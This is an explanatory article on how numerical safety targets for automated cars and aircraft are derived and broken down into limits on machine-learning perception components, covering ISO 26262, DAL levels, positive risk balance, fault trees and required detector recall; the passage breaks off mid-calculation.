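# Quantitative Safety Requirements for Machine Learning in Autonomous Vehicles and Aircraft, and How Software Is Checked Against Them

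## Why trained models need a different kind of safety requirement

Cars that drive themselves for part of a journey and aircraft systems that watch a taxiway through a camera depend on machine-learning (ML) models, often neural networks, which engineers train on examples instead of writing line by line. The engineers collect examples, such as photographs in which people have marked every pedestrian, and a learning algorithm adjusts a mathematical function, the model, until its outputs match the marks. The model gives the right answer on most new inputs, but its developers cannot list in advance the ones it will get wrong. Car and aircraft makers' existing methods for keeping software faults from hurting people assume that engineers can remove a mistake once they find it. A trained model also needs a numerical requirement that limits how often the vehicle may cause harm and, given that limit,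 how often the model may err.

### Where trained models sit in a vehicle

Engineers commonly divide an automated driving system into four functions. Perception turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a list of objects and their positions. Prediction estimates where other road users will go. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns that path and speed into steering and braking commands.

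Trained models can serve in all four. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) shows a typical architecture in which perception alone contains eight computer-vision components, and the modules that merge their results may also be trained. A trained predictor might output a set of likely near-term destinations for each pedestrian. For planning, designers can choose between conventional path-finding and reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. They have a similar choice for control.

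Instead of dividing the task, some developers train a single network to turn raw sensor data into steering commands. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) advises against encouraging this "end-to-end" design. Any internal structure in such a network can change arbitrarily when engineers retrain it on slightly different data, so there is no stable part they could set a requirement for.

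*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through the example of an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft. A neural network checks each image from a forward-facing camera for a No Entry sign. A further step confirms the sign only if the network detects it in enough images out of a group of twelve, and a controller then alerts the crew. The network alone is the ML model, while the ML component also includes the steps that prepare the images and combine the network's outputs. The model and the component can have quite different error rates, because the component can still find a sign that the model missed in a few images.

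### Hazards, requirements and the safety case

A hazard, which aviation engineers call a failure condition, is a condition or behaviour of the vehicle that can lead to harm. In Pai's example, the hazard is that the crew receives no warning of a prohibited area. Overlooking the sign in one image is not yet a hazard, because eleven other images may still produce the warning.

A safety requirement states what a system or part must do, or how rarely it may fail, so that a hazard stays acceptably unlikely. Engineers first write requirements for the whole vehicle, then refine them step by step until each piece of hardware and software has its own. All of these requirements apply within an operational design domain (ODD), the specified conditions in which the system is meant to operate. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety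 method behind BMW's first "eyes-off" system, which lets the driver look away from the road in motorway traffic jams. The ODD in its simplified example covers German motorways at up to 60 km/h, by day, by night and in tunnels, but excludes rain and construction sites.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for its stated use. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) lists its usual contents: the hazards, the requirements that mitigate them, the steps that refine those requirements down to the software, and the results of verification and testing. The safety case must also argue that the list of hazards is complete enough, which no test result can settle.

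### Integrity levels in cars and aircraft

Not every requirement deserves the same effort. Both industries therefore grade requirements by integrity level, which sets how rigorous development must be.

For cars the grade is the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), defined in ISO 26262, the international standard on malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers rate a hazard in a given situation on three scales:

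- severity of the possible injury, from S0 to S3;
- exposure, meaning how often or how long vehicles are in that situation, from E0 to E4;
- controllability, meaning how far the driver or other people could still prevent the harm, from C0 to C3, where C3 is the hardest to control.

The worst combination (S3, E4, C3) gives ASIL D. As long as no rating reaches zero, each step down on one scale lowers the grade by one, through C and B to A and then to QM, "quality management", which calls for no special safety measures. Werling and colleagues give the example of an automated car following another car, which steers around a vehicle stopped between two lanes. The automated car must then react or hit the stopped vehicle. They assume that this happens once in 50 hours of operation (E2), that nobody else will prevent the collision (C3) and that it can be fatal (S3). Exposure is two steps below its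 maximum, so the hazard gets ASIL B.

In aviation the grade is the development assurance level (DAL). The severity of the failure condition determines both the DAL and a quantitative safety target, which is an upper limit on how often the condition may occur. The table takes these limits from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance for large aeroplanes, and the DAL letters from Schumann's *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*.

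| Severity | Typical effect | Limit, average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, normally loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | 10⁻³ | D |
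| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E |

The DAL required for Schumann's runway-sign classifier depends on how it is used, because that determines who catches its mistakes, even though the task of recognising signs stays the same. If the classifier only announces signs to a pilot who remains in charge, it needs DAL D. If it can also trigger an emergency stop, it needs DAL C. For autonomous taxiing, *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) gives the level as B or A, depending on the category of aircraft.

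IEC 61508, the general industrial standard from which ISO 26262 descends, ties integrity levels to failure rates. For a function in continuous use, its highest level corresponds to between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. ISO 26262 dropped that link, so its integrity levels, the ASILs, do not correspond to failure rates. Werling and colleagues calculate a permissible failure probability for the blocked-lane case, but to comply with ISO 26262 they still have to look up the ASIL from the three ratings.

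### Why conventional software has a level but no failure probability

Hardware fails at random. One of two identical brake sensors may last a year and the other twenty, and nobody can predict which, but the failure rate across a thousand of them is fairly steady. Engineers take such rates from databases and field experience and combine them in a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of parts lead to a hazard. They then compare the result with the target. Hardware also gets an integrity level because its design may be flawed.

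Software does not wear out. A mistake in a program is there from the first day, and the program will go wrong every time the triggering input occurs until the mistake is corrected. Nobody can test every state of a complex system, so the FAA instead accepts "development assurance", which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation, with a rigour that depends on the severity of the possible effects. Its European counterpart, EASA, explains that for development errors, an objective such as "extremely improbable" becomes a level of confidence in the development process.

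In practice, rigour means following lists of methods. Salay and Czarnecki count 83 software methods in ISO 26262, and the recommendations become stricter as the ASIL rises. For example, the standard makes no recommendation on independent parallel redundancy in the software at ASIL A and B, but recommends it at C and highly recommends it at D. DO-178C, issued in December 2011, applies to airborne software. According to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), it covers planning, development, verification and configuration management, with separate tables of objectives by software level.

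Werling and colleagues say that software has no numerical reliability requirement because no broadly accepted method exists for validating software reliability statistically. Rigour takes the place of that measurement, without any assumption that the software is perfect.

### What changes with a trained model

The development methods assume that engineers have a specification, a statement of correct behaviour against which they can check each step. Many perception tasks have no such specification. People can recognise a pedestrian but cannot write down rules that cover a child in a costume or someone half hidden by a van. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) states that correct outputs can be completely specified only for the most trivial applications.

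Training examples do not replace a specification, because they cover only themselves and may under-represent rare, dangerous cases, whereas a specification also covers inputs that nobody has seen yet. Their labels can also be inconsistent. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) cites an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with themselves only 81% of the time.

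Salay and Czarnecki estimated how many of ISO 26262's verification and testing methods still apply when a specification is missing or a model can't be interpreted, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods apply, even if engineers can read the implementation. With a specification but a model that nobody can interpret, only a quarter of the verification methods apply, though nearly all the testing methods do. Partial specifications make some of the lost methods usable again. For example, a rule that no pedestrian is more than nine feet tall lets a program reject some false detections.

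Without a specification, engineers rely more on testing, which reveals errors in the model that they cannot simply correct. Werling and colleagues give the example of a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres, with a position error of at most one metre. Intensive testing will always find cases that violate this requirement, however hard the developers work. Developers who followed ISO 26262's rule of resolving every identified error would therefore never finish.

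Once training has stopped, a model is a fixed function, as Pai describes it, and an image that it misreads today it will misread in the same way tomorrow. In that respect it resembles conventional software with a bug more than a worn part that fails at random. Shahbeigi and Hawkins call ML components "non-deterministic", but the word suits training better than use, because training twice on the same data may produce two different models, as Salay and colleagues point out.

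How can a fixed function have a failure probability? The chance lies in the inputs. Pai defines the probability of failure as

P(failure) = Σ e(x) · p(x), summed over all possible inputs x,

where e(x) is 1 if the model's answer to input x is wrong and 0 if it is right, and p(x) is the probability that x occurs in operation. The model fixes e, and the world supplies p.

An invented example shows how much p matters. Suppose a sign detector in operation errs on 1 in 10,000 clear images and 1 in 100 foggy ones. At an airport where 1% of images are foggy, the failure probability is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.0002 per image. Where 20% are foggy, it is 0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 0.0021. The same model has about ten times the error rate at the second airport. An error rate therefore means very little without a stated distribution of inputs, and calculating one requires an ODD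 that specifies what share of images will be foggy, not just that fog is permitted.

The formula would apply equally well to an ordinary program with a bug, but the two cases differ in practice. Programmers remove the bugs they know of, and those that remain are, with luck, too rare to measure. Developers of a trained model know that it still makes errors, and these are common enough to estimate their rate by sampling. This makes a numerical safety requirement possible and hard to avoid.

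That number still differs from a hardware failure rate because sensors wear out one at a time, whereas every vehicle that carries the same model will misread the same image. An unusual sign or a new style of road marking can therefore make every vehicle in a fleet fail at the same place while the average rate stays low.

### What the newer road standards add

ISO 26262 covers departures from the intended function and assumes that the function itself is safe. If slowing down for potholes is not a requirement, the analysis does not consider potholes. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that a system can cause without malfunctioning, for example because its perception is not good enough. It allows qualitative or quantitative criteria for acceptable risk, but its examples are mostly quantitative, according to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023).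 One example is positive risk balance, which requires the automated system to cause less harm on average than human driving in the same conditions.

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to machine learning and shifts much of the focus from code to data. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the specification to a stop-sign detector. Analysis of the vehicle gives a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. The ML component must then detect a stop sign, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres.

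Werling and colleagues object to this step. They write that ISO 21448 calls for engineers to break a vehicle-level target down into component performance but is vague about the method, and that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes this has already been done. They may have an interest in making this criticism because they propose their own framework, but Hawkins's example supports it. The example lists relevant factors, including frame rate, speed and braking distance, but gives the 95% figure without a calculation that leads to it. Pai finds the same gap in the guidance available for aircraft.

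### Two meanings of "trace"

Engineers use "trace" for two unrelated things, and both matter for checking a requirement. A trace link records what a requirement came from, what implements it or what tests it. In the stop-sign example, one trace link connects the 95% requirement to the permitted misses per 1,000 miles it was derived from, and others connect it to the training images, the model and the test results. These links let an engineer who changes the model find every requirement the change affects.

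A runtime trace is a time-stamped recording of a running system: its inputs, internal values and outputs. For the stop-sign detector, it might contain the camera frames, the reported detections and the car's position and speed. A monitor is a program that reads the trace and reports whether the system met the requirement. Here it would count how many of the frames taken within 80 metres of a stop sign have a correct detection. It needs the signs' true positions, from a map or from a person who has looked at the frames, because the detector's own output cannot reveal a sign it missed.

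## How a tolerable rate of harm becomes a limit on one component

To calculate a figure such as the 95% detection rate in Hawkins's stop-sign example, engineers start from a risk acceptance criterion, the limit on how much harm the whole vehicle may cause. They divide the allowed harm among the hazards and work out how often the vehicle may behave dangerously in each one. Then they decide how much of that dangerous behavior a single component may contribute.

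### Aviation's fixed scale

The limit for a catastrophic failure condition, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, dates from Concorde. An older European guidance text, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, gives the reasoning. Failures of aircraft systems accounted for about 10% of serious accidents, and regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They therefore allowed all such failures together to cause one serious accident per ten million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.

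Engineers could compare a design with this total only after analysing every system on the aircraft. According to the FAA, the British authority avoided this problem by assuming that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and giving each an equal share of the total, 10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹. *AMJ25.1309 Change15* describes the number 100 as arbitrary. If an aircraft had 300 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, the total would be three times what the regulators intended.

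The FAA has kept the values because aircraft designed to them have been safe enough in service, and it stresses that they are not accident-rate goals. It also combines them with rules that need no calculation. With few exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. A calculated value of 10⁻⁹ is also not enough if experience suggests the condition can occur.

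### Human drivers as the yardstick for cars

The limit for automated cars is often based on the harm human drivers cause, an approach called positive risk balance. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving took this approach in 2017, writing that licensing is justifiable only if a system is expected to cause less harm than human drivers.

Werling and colleagues write BMW's criterion as

k · λ(system) < λ(human),

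where λ is the average number of injuries per hour of driving and k is a safety factor greater than 1. The condition must hold separately for all injuries, for severe and fatal injuries together, and for deaths alone, so a drop in bruises cannot make up for an extra death. In their example, which uses illustrative figures, people driving for 10⁹ hours cause 750 slight injuries, 140 severe ones and 10 deaths. The human rate of severe and fatal injuries is then 150 / 10⁹, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. With a safety factor of 2, the system would have to stay below 7.5 × 10⁻⁸.

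BMW counts only crashes that the automated car causes, and excludes those in which another road user misbehaves and the car cannot prevent the collision. For a fair comparison, the figure for human drivers has to exclude them too.

The human rate also depends heavily on which driving one counts. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) start from 252.8 billion kilometres driven on German motorways in 2019 and 19,980 accidents that they class as severe or fatal. At an average speed of 100 km/h, this gives one accident in about 130,000 hours, or 8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. A developer who adopted this rate would have about 50 times as much harm to distribute as one who adopted BMW's illustrative rate.

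*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) therefore advises using figures that match the system's own ODD rather than a generic national fatality rate. It also mentions stricter benchmarks, such as comparing only with unimpaired drivers or aiming for no at-fault losses at all. Werling and colleagues note that a narrow ODD can itself tighten the limit, because people may rarely crash there.

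The target can instead be a fixed rate. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, trace the targets in existing safety standards to "minimum endogenous mortality", the lowest natural death rate of any age group. A technical system may add only a small fraction to it. Werling and colleagues take this rate as 2 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per year and allow one twentieth of it, 10⁻⁵ per year, which is 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for someone who spends 400 hours a year in the car. They find that the ASIL table in ISO 26262 implies a limit of similar size. The table is the same for every ODD, but the rate for human drivers varies, so an ASIL can be stricter than positive risk balance where people drive badly and too lenient where they drive well.

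### From an injury rate to a limit on one behaviour

With a total in hand, engineers list the situations in which the vehicle could cause harm and reserve part of the total for each. Werling and colleagues distinguish two cases. Some situations are short events that demand a reaction, such as a car cutting in. For these, the rate of injuries is

λ(injury) = λ(s) · p(b) · p(c) · p(i),

where λ(s) is how often the situation arises per hour, p(b) is the probability that the automated car behaves dangerously in it, p(c) is the probability that a collision follows, and p(i) is the probability that the collision causes an injury of the given severity. Engineers estimate the first factor from fleet data, the collision probability from simple physics or simulation, and the injury probability from accident statistics and crash simulations. They then solve for p(b).

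Suppose, with figures chosen only for illustration, that a developer reserves a tenth of the 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ above for cut-ins, which leaves 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ severe or fatal injuries per hour. A dangerous cut-in happens 0.1 times per hour, or once in ten hours. If the car fails to brake in time, it hits the other car in half of the cases, and 5% of those collisions cause a severe or fatal injury. Then

p(b) = 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ / (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.05) = 3 × 10⁻⁶.

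The car is allowed to fail in about three cut-ins per million. At one cut-in every ten hours, that is one failure in 3.3 million hours of driving. An error in any input changes the limit by the same factor. For example, if 10% of the collisions cause such an injury instead of 5%, the limit halves.

Other situations last for a while, and a failure at any moment is dangerous. An example is following a truck, where the car might suddenly accelerate. Here the formula becomes

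λ(injury) = p(s) · λ(b) · p(c) · p(i),

where p(s) is the share of driving time that the situation takes up and λ(b) is the rate of dangerous behaviour per hour spent in it. If the car follows trucks for 20% of the time, the same budget and the same collision and injury probabilities allow λ(b) = 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ / (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.05), or 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. That is one failure in about 670,000 hours behind trucks.

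Before setting a requirement, engineers calculate the risk as if the car never reacted (p(b) = 1). The table shows this risk for two of BMW's illustrative cases and for the cut-in.

| Situation | Times per hour | Collision probability | Injury probability | Injuries per hour with no reaction | Budget per hour | Allowed failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree falls just ahead | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 0.1 (severe) | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Accepted as it is | No limit |
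| Stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane | 0.02 | 1 | 0.1 (fatal) | 2 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Another car cuts in | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 (severe or fatal) | 2.5 × 10⁻³ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

In BMW's example, falling trees are so rare that they need no requirement, but the blocked lane needs a strict one. When a limit is lower than the sensors could plausibly achieve, developers can change the product instead. In another BMW example, they drop automatic lane changes for this reason.

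Werling and colleagues limit the number of situations by describing only what affects the consequences. Rain makes a late reaction more likely, but they do not count it as a separate situation at this stage because the resulting collision is the same. This shortcut works less well when one circumstance affects several factors at once. For instance, a truck's length can make it harder to track, and hitting a truck can also cause different injuries.

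Suppose that trucks make up 10% of cut-ins, that the car fails ten times as often with them, and that collisions with them are four times as likely to injure someone. Multiplying the average failure probability by the average injury probability then gives half the true risk. Engineers can avoid this underestimate by treating trucks as a separate situation or by using pessimistic values for both probabilities.

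### Dividing the limit with a fault tree

The limit of three failures per million cut-ins applies to the whole car. Engineers usually divide it among components with a fault tree. They add the probabilities of failures when any one of them is enough to cause the hazard, and multiply them when the failures are independent and must all happen together. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) divides automated driving into environment perception, trajectory planning and actuator management. A developer might allow perception two failures per million cut-ins and the other two components half a failure each.

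Redundancy makes perception's share of the limit easier to meet. If perception fails only when two sensor channels both miss the car, and the channels fail independently, each may miss it with a probability of √(2 × 10⁻⁶), or about 1.4 times in a thousand. This makes the requirement on each trained model about 700 times looser, but it depends on the channels failing independently. If 1% of one channel's misses have a cause that also makes the other miss the car, both will miss it in at least 14 cut-ins per million, seven times the limit.

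To check whether failures are independent, the FAA asks for studies of equipment installed close together, outside events such as fire or bird strike, and shared errors in specification, design, manufacture and maintenance. Shared training data should be studied for the same reason. In BMW's example of three sensors that vote on emergency braking, engineers train each channel on separate data to make simultaneous failures less likely. But Werling and colleagues warn that radar and lidar can still both fail to distinguish a stationary object from its background.

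Two failures can also be unacceptable even when their combined probability meets the overall limit. FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule in force since September 2024, restricts catastrophic conditions that arise from two failures if one of them can stay hidden for more than one flight. In an example from the agency's guidance, the first failure has a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ and the hidden one 4 × 10⁻³. Their product is 10⁻⁹, but the design does not comply because the hidden failure is more likely than 1 in 1,000. A similar cap would make sense for redundant trained models, since a design could otherwise meet the overall limit by pairing an excellent channel with a very poor one.

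Applying fault trees to trained models needs some justification, because the standards use probabilities only for random faults. Kläs and colleagues argue that the target for a safety function covers all its failures, whatever their cause. Faults very likely remain in a trained component, and engineers have good methods for estimating how often these will cause failures. In their example, the probability that the component overlooks a stop sign without giving a warning must be at most 0.002. They take this number as given and do not show the fault tree that would produce it.

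Fault trees are also poorly suited to perception because they treat each event as either happening or not. A car that detects an obstacle late may still brake enough to turn a fatal crash into a mild one. Werling and colleagues therefore use fault trees for early estimates and later replace them with Bayesian networks, which can represent how late a detection is and how that depends on speed or weather.

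### Limits on sequences of misperceptions

Missing an object in a single frame rarely causes a crash, just as one missed image does not stop Pai's taxiing aircraft from recognising a sign. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, build this into a template for safety arguments called ISCaP, which the University of Waterloo developed with the car supplier DENSO. They define a hazardous misperception pattern as a driving situation together with the sequences of perception errors that would make the car behave dangerously in it. The probability of a crash due to misperception must then satisfy

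P(crash) ≤ R + Σ (crash probability × pattern probability × situation probability),

where the sum runs over all identified patterns. The pattern probability is the chance that the errors occur in the given situation, and the crash probability is the chance that they then lead to a crash. R covers dangerous misperceptions that nobody has identified. Developers can read the formula from left to right to distribute a budget, or from right to left to see what a given detector achieves.

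The case study works backward from a crash to the detector. A car drives at up to 40 km/h towards a stopped car, and a lidar-based detector processes ten frames per second. A tracker keeps following an object through short gaps in detection and drops it only after nine consecutive misses. Using physics and simulation, the researchers found that interrupting braking for 0.48 seconds, or five frames, can be enough to cause a crash. A crash therefore requires the detector to miss the stopped car in at least 9 + 5 = 14 frames, out of at most 55 during the approach.

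On recordings from Karlsruhe, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of ordinary frames and 4.5% of crowded ones. Salay and colleagues allowed for sampling error by using upper limits of 6.7% and 11%. The second is much higher because they had only 67 crowded frames. Treating each miss as independent, they calculated the probability of 14 or more misses as

Σ C(55, n) · pⁿ · (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ⁿ, summed from n = 14 to 55.

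This gives about 1 in 87,000 for ordinary scenes and 1 in 490 for crowded ones. Weighted by how common each type of scene is, these average 1 in 10,000 approaches.

Nearly 90% of that figure comes from crowded scenes, which make up about 4% of the total. The detector did no worse in them, but there were too few frames to show that it did well. Recording more crowded scenes could therefore lower the calculated risk more than retraining would. With an upper limit of 6.7% for both types, the figure would drop to about 1 in 85,000.

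The study's final bound is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, whereas BMW's illustrative figure of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ is per hour. At 36,000 frames an hour, the study's bound amounts to 0.008 crashes per hour, or about one every 126 hours. It is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes a stopped car at every junction and a crash whenever 14 frames fail. It also applies to a single research detector with no second sensor as backup.

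In another respect, the bound is too optimistic. The researchers concede that misses are not independent when a car looks unusual, because a detector that fails to recognise it once will probably fail in every frame. If one stopped car in 1,000 were invisible to the detector in this way, the probability of a dangerous sequence would be at least 1 in 1,000 per approach, ten times the calculated figure, however many frames the detector processed per second.

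### From perception errors to time between collisions

Oboril and colleagues, from Intel and Mobileye, use a simpler model. They multiply the rate of serious perception errors by the share of time in which such an error would cause a collision. The inverse of the result is the mean time between failures (MTBF), where a failure is a collision severe enough to cause serious or fatal injury. They aim for an MTBF of 10⁶ or 10⁷ hours, 10 to 100 times the figure for human drivers.

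The estimate of how much time cars spend in dangerous situations comes from drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. A car counted as being in a dangerous situation if the vehicle ahead was slowing down, or if the car would reach a slower vehicle within five seconds.

| Speed, km/h | Share of driving time | Share of that time in a dangerous situation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 0.234 | 0.308 | 0.072 |
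| 100–130 | 0.640 | 0.176 | 0.113 |
| 130–180 | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| All | 1 | | 0.199 |

About a fifth of serious misses would thus end in a collision. To average 10⁶ hours between collisions, the car may have at most 10⁻⁶ / 0.199, or about 5 × 10⁻⁶, serious misses per hour. Oboril and colleagues summarise this as an error rate below 10⁻⁵, but a car with exactly 10⁻⁵ serious misses per hour would average only about 500,000 hours between collisions, half the target.

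The model multiplies two numbers on the assumption that errors are no more common in dangerous situations than elsewhere. That assumption may not hold for stationary vehicles, which are both dangerous and hard for some sensors to detect. But the collision rate could be at most five times the calculated one, which would happen if every miss occurred in a dangerous situation and caused a collision. A limit of 10⁻⁶ misses per hour would be safe even then. In the ISCaP case study, by contrast, the calculation multiplies the probabilities of many misses, and dependence between them can change the result a thousandfold.

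The definition of one error is less clear. When the researchers tested a lidar detector on 1.4 hours of recordings, they found three serious misses that lasted 17 frames in total. They counted each frame as an error, which gave about 12 errors per hour and an estimate of one collision every 25 minutes. Counting each miss as one error would have given about two per hour. They acknowledge that their method treats one miss of 500 frames like 100 misses of five frames, although a car may well avoid a collision during the short ones. The academic detector they tested finds only about 90% of objects, so the result is weak evidence about commercial systems, but it shows that a requirement "per hour" needs a definition of the event it limits.

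The motorway calculation also leaves out false alarms. In this traffic, a false alarm would have to cause hard braking for more than a second before a severe rear-end collision became likely. Developers still cannot ignore false alarms, because making a detector more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms. Werling and colleagues point out that a safeguard for one rare situation can raise the risk of needless braking throughout the drive. The component therefore needs separate limits for misses and false alarms.

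### Sufficient and necessary conditions

Engineers can calculate the best and worst cases even when they don't know how errors depend on each other. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) does this for a car that drives along a straight road at constant speed and must stop for stationary objects. As the car approaches an object, its perception system has several chances to detect that the car must brake, and a collision occurs only if it misses all of them.

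In the worst case, the chances to detect an object all fail together, and having several is no better than having only the most reliable one. If the component's failure probability is low enough for this case, the car is safe enough however the errors are related. Suppose the target is fewer than one collision per 100,000 kilometres and there is at most one object per 100 kilometres. A failure probability below 0.001 in one frame is then enough, since 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵ collisions per kilometre.

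To show that a car is unsafe, Vaicenavicius and colleagues assume that errors are independent from frame to frame. A system that overestimates the distance in one frame will tend to do so in the next, so independence is the most favourable case a developer can reasonably hope for. If the car misses the target even under this assumption, the component has failed a necessary condition.

The gap between the two conditions shows how much depends on whether errors occur together. With exactly one object per 100 kilometres and five equally reliable chances to detect it, the car is certain to fail the target only if the failure probability per frame exceeds about 25%, because 0.25⁵ is roughly 0.001. Between 0.1% and 25%, the error rate per frame is not enough to determine whether the car meets the target, so developers must either measure how often errors occur together or design the system to meet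 the stricter 0.1% limit.

### Missing hazards and changing rates

All of these methods distribute a budget over a list of hazards, so a hazard missing from the list gets no requirement. Werling and colleagues know of no method that can guarantee a complete list. They combine systematic analysis by experts with data from the road to make omissions less likely.

ISCaP at least includes a term, R, for unknown hazards, though its case study does not give it a value. A US catalogue of situations that precede crashes covers 99.4% of reported crashes of cars and other light vehicles, and Salay and colleagues suggest that the remaining 0.6% could be a starting point for setting R. But the catalogue describes crashes with human drivers. Automated cars may crash for reasons that hardly ever affect human drivers, and the 0.6% does not account for those. Developers can reserve part of the risk budget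 for unknown hazards, but how much to reserve is a matter of judgement.

Even if the list were complete, its rates could change, and Werling and colleagues expect that automated cars may themselves shift them. In the cut-in example, suppose that automated cars leave larger gaps than people do, and that other drivers use these gaps to change lanes. If dangerous cut-ins rise from 0.1 to 0.3 per hour, the limit for the same car drops from three failures per million to one.

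The underlying data can be unreliable. Oboril and colleagues used about 150 hours of drone recordings and found that the distribution of speeds still changed considerably with each recording they added. The recordings also show how people drive, and an automated car may get into dangerous situations more often or less often than a human driver.

The vehicle may also operate outside the conditions for which its developers set the limit. The stop-sign component of Kläs and colleagues is intended for German roads, but a driver may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its signs. Kläs and colleagues count every image from outside the intended conditions as a failure, because nobody has tested the model there. If 0.05% of images come from outside these conditions, the permitted error rate within them drops from 0.2% to 0.15%. They also allow for this share to grow over time, so a model that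 met its limit at launch can exceed it later even if the model itself hasn't changed.

### Whether an average is the right target

Positive risk balance compares averages over many hours and many people, and some safety researchers reject that as the measure of a safe vehicle. Koopman and Widen state this objection in the title of *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), which *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites.

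The average rate of harm can fall while some people face more danger. Suppose that human drivers severely injure or kill 120 car occupants and 30 pedestrians in 10⁹ hours, and an automated system severely injures or kills 60 of each. The total drops from 150 to 120, but twice as many pedestrians are harmed, and they neither bought the system nor agreed to its use. BMW's separate limits for each severity would not reveal this. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* therefore asks developers to consider whether a system puts vulnerable road users at increased risk.

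Defenders of the average can reply that delaying the system would leave 30 more people injured or killed for every 10⁹ hours of driving. This is a reasonable argument if the only choice is between releasing this system and keeping human drivers. Often, though, developers could instead improve pedestrian detection first or keep the system on motorways, where pedestrians are rare.

A developer can also keep the average and add a limit for each group. In the example, the system would pass for occupants and fail for pedestrians. Smaller groups have fewer accidents, so each limit is lower and harder to demonstrate. Vaicenavicius and colleagues expect targets that account for fairness to be easier to meet through conditions on components than through road tests of whole vehicles.

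A risk budget can also permit careless behaviour that seldom causes a crash. For example, a car might pass one stop sign per hour and never stop when it detects nobody coming. If this leads to a collision once in ten million times, and 5% of those collisions cause a severe or fatal injury, the risk is 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. That would fit within the budget for cut-ins, and by the reasoning used to ignore falling trees in BMW's example, the car would need no requirement to stop, even though a human driver who did the same would be breaking the law every hour.

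Rules for behaviour can supplement the limit on harm. For planning, Oboril and colleagues assume that the car keeps the safe distances defined by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for careful driving. The UN's requirement that automated vehicles pose no unreasonable risk also allows for criteria beyond an average rate of harm.

Kläs and colleagues propose a second criterion beside the numerical target, which requires developers to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable". It is meant for components whose target is so loose that a developer could meet it while leaving obvious faults in place. The car that ignores stop signs is an example. Making it stop would hardly change the average, but it would take little effort, so this criterion would require the developer to do it.

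## How a component limit becomes a required model accuracy

A fault tree can end with a limit such as one missed sign in 5,000. Engineers training the model need figures they can measure on labelled images, and they mostly use recall and precision. Recall is the share of real objects that the model finds, and precision is the share of reported objects that are real. A detector that finds 90 of 100 signs and also reports 10 that don't exist has a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.9.

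To turn the component limit into a required recall, engineers must describe how errors in single images combine to cause a dangerous failure. Pai has done this for an aircraft, and a group at the University of York has done it for a car. Both results depend heavily on whether an error in one image makes an error in the next more likely.

### A recall of 0.9 for a runway-sign detector

Pai, at NASA's Ames Research Center, derives the required recall for the braking system that warns a taxiing crew of No Entry signs. The design and most of its figures come from Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*. The pilot still looks out for the signs, so a missing warning is a minor failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Over an average flight of four hours, that limit allows 4 × 10⁻³, and the fault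 tree allots a tenth of this, 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, to signs that the ML component misses. An aircraft encounters two such signs per flight on average, so the allowance is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or one missed sign in 5,000.

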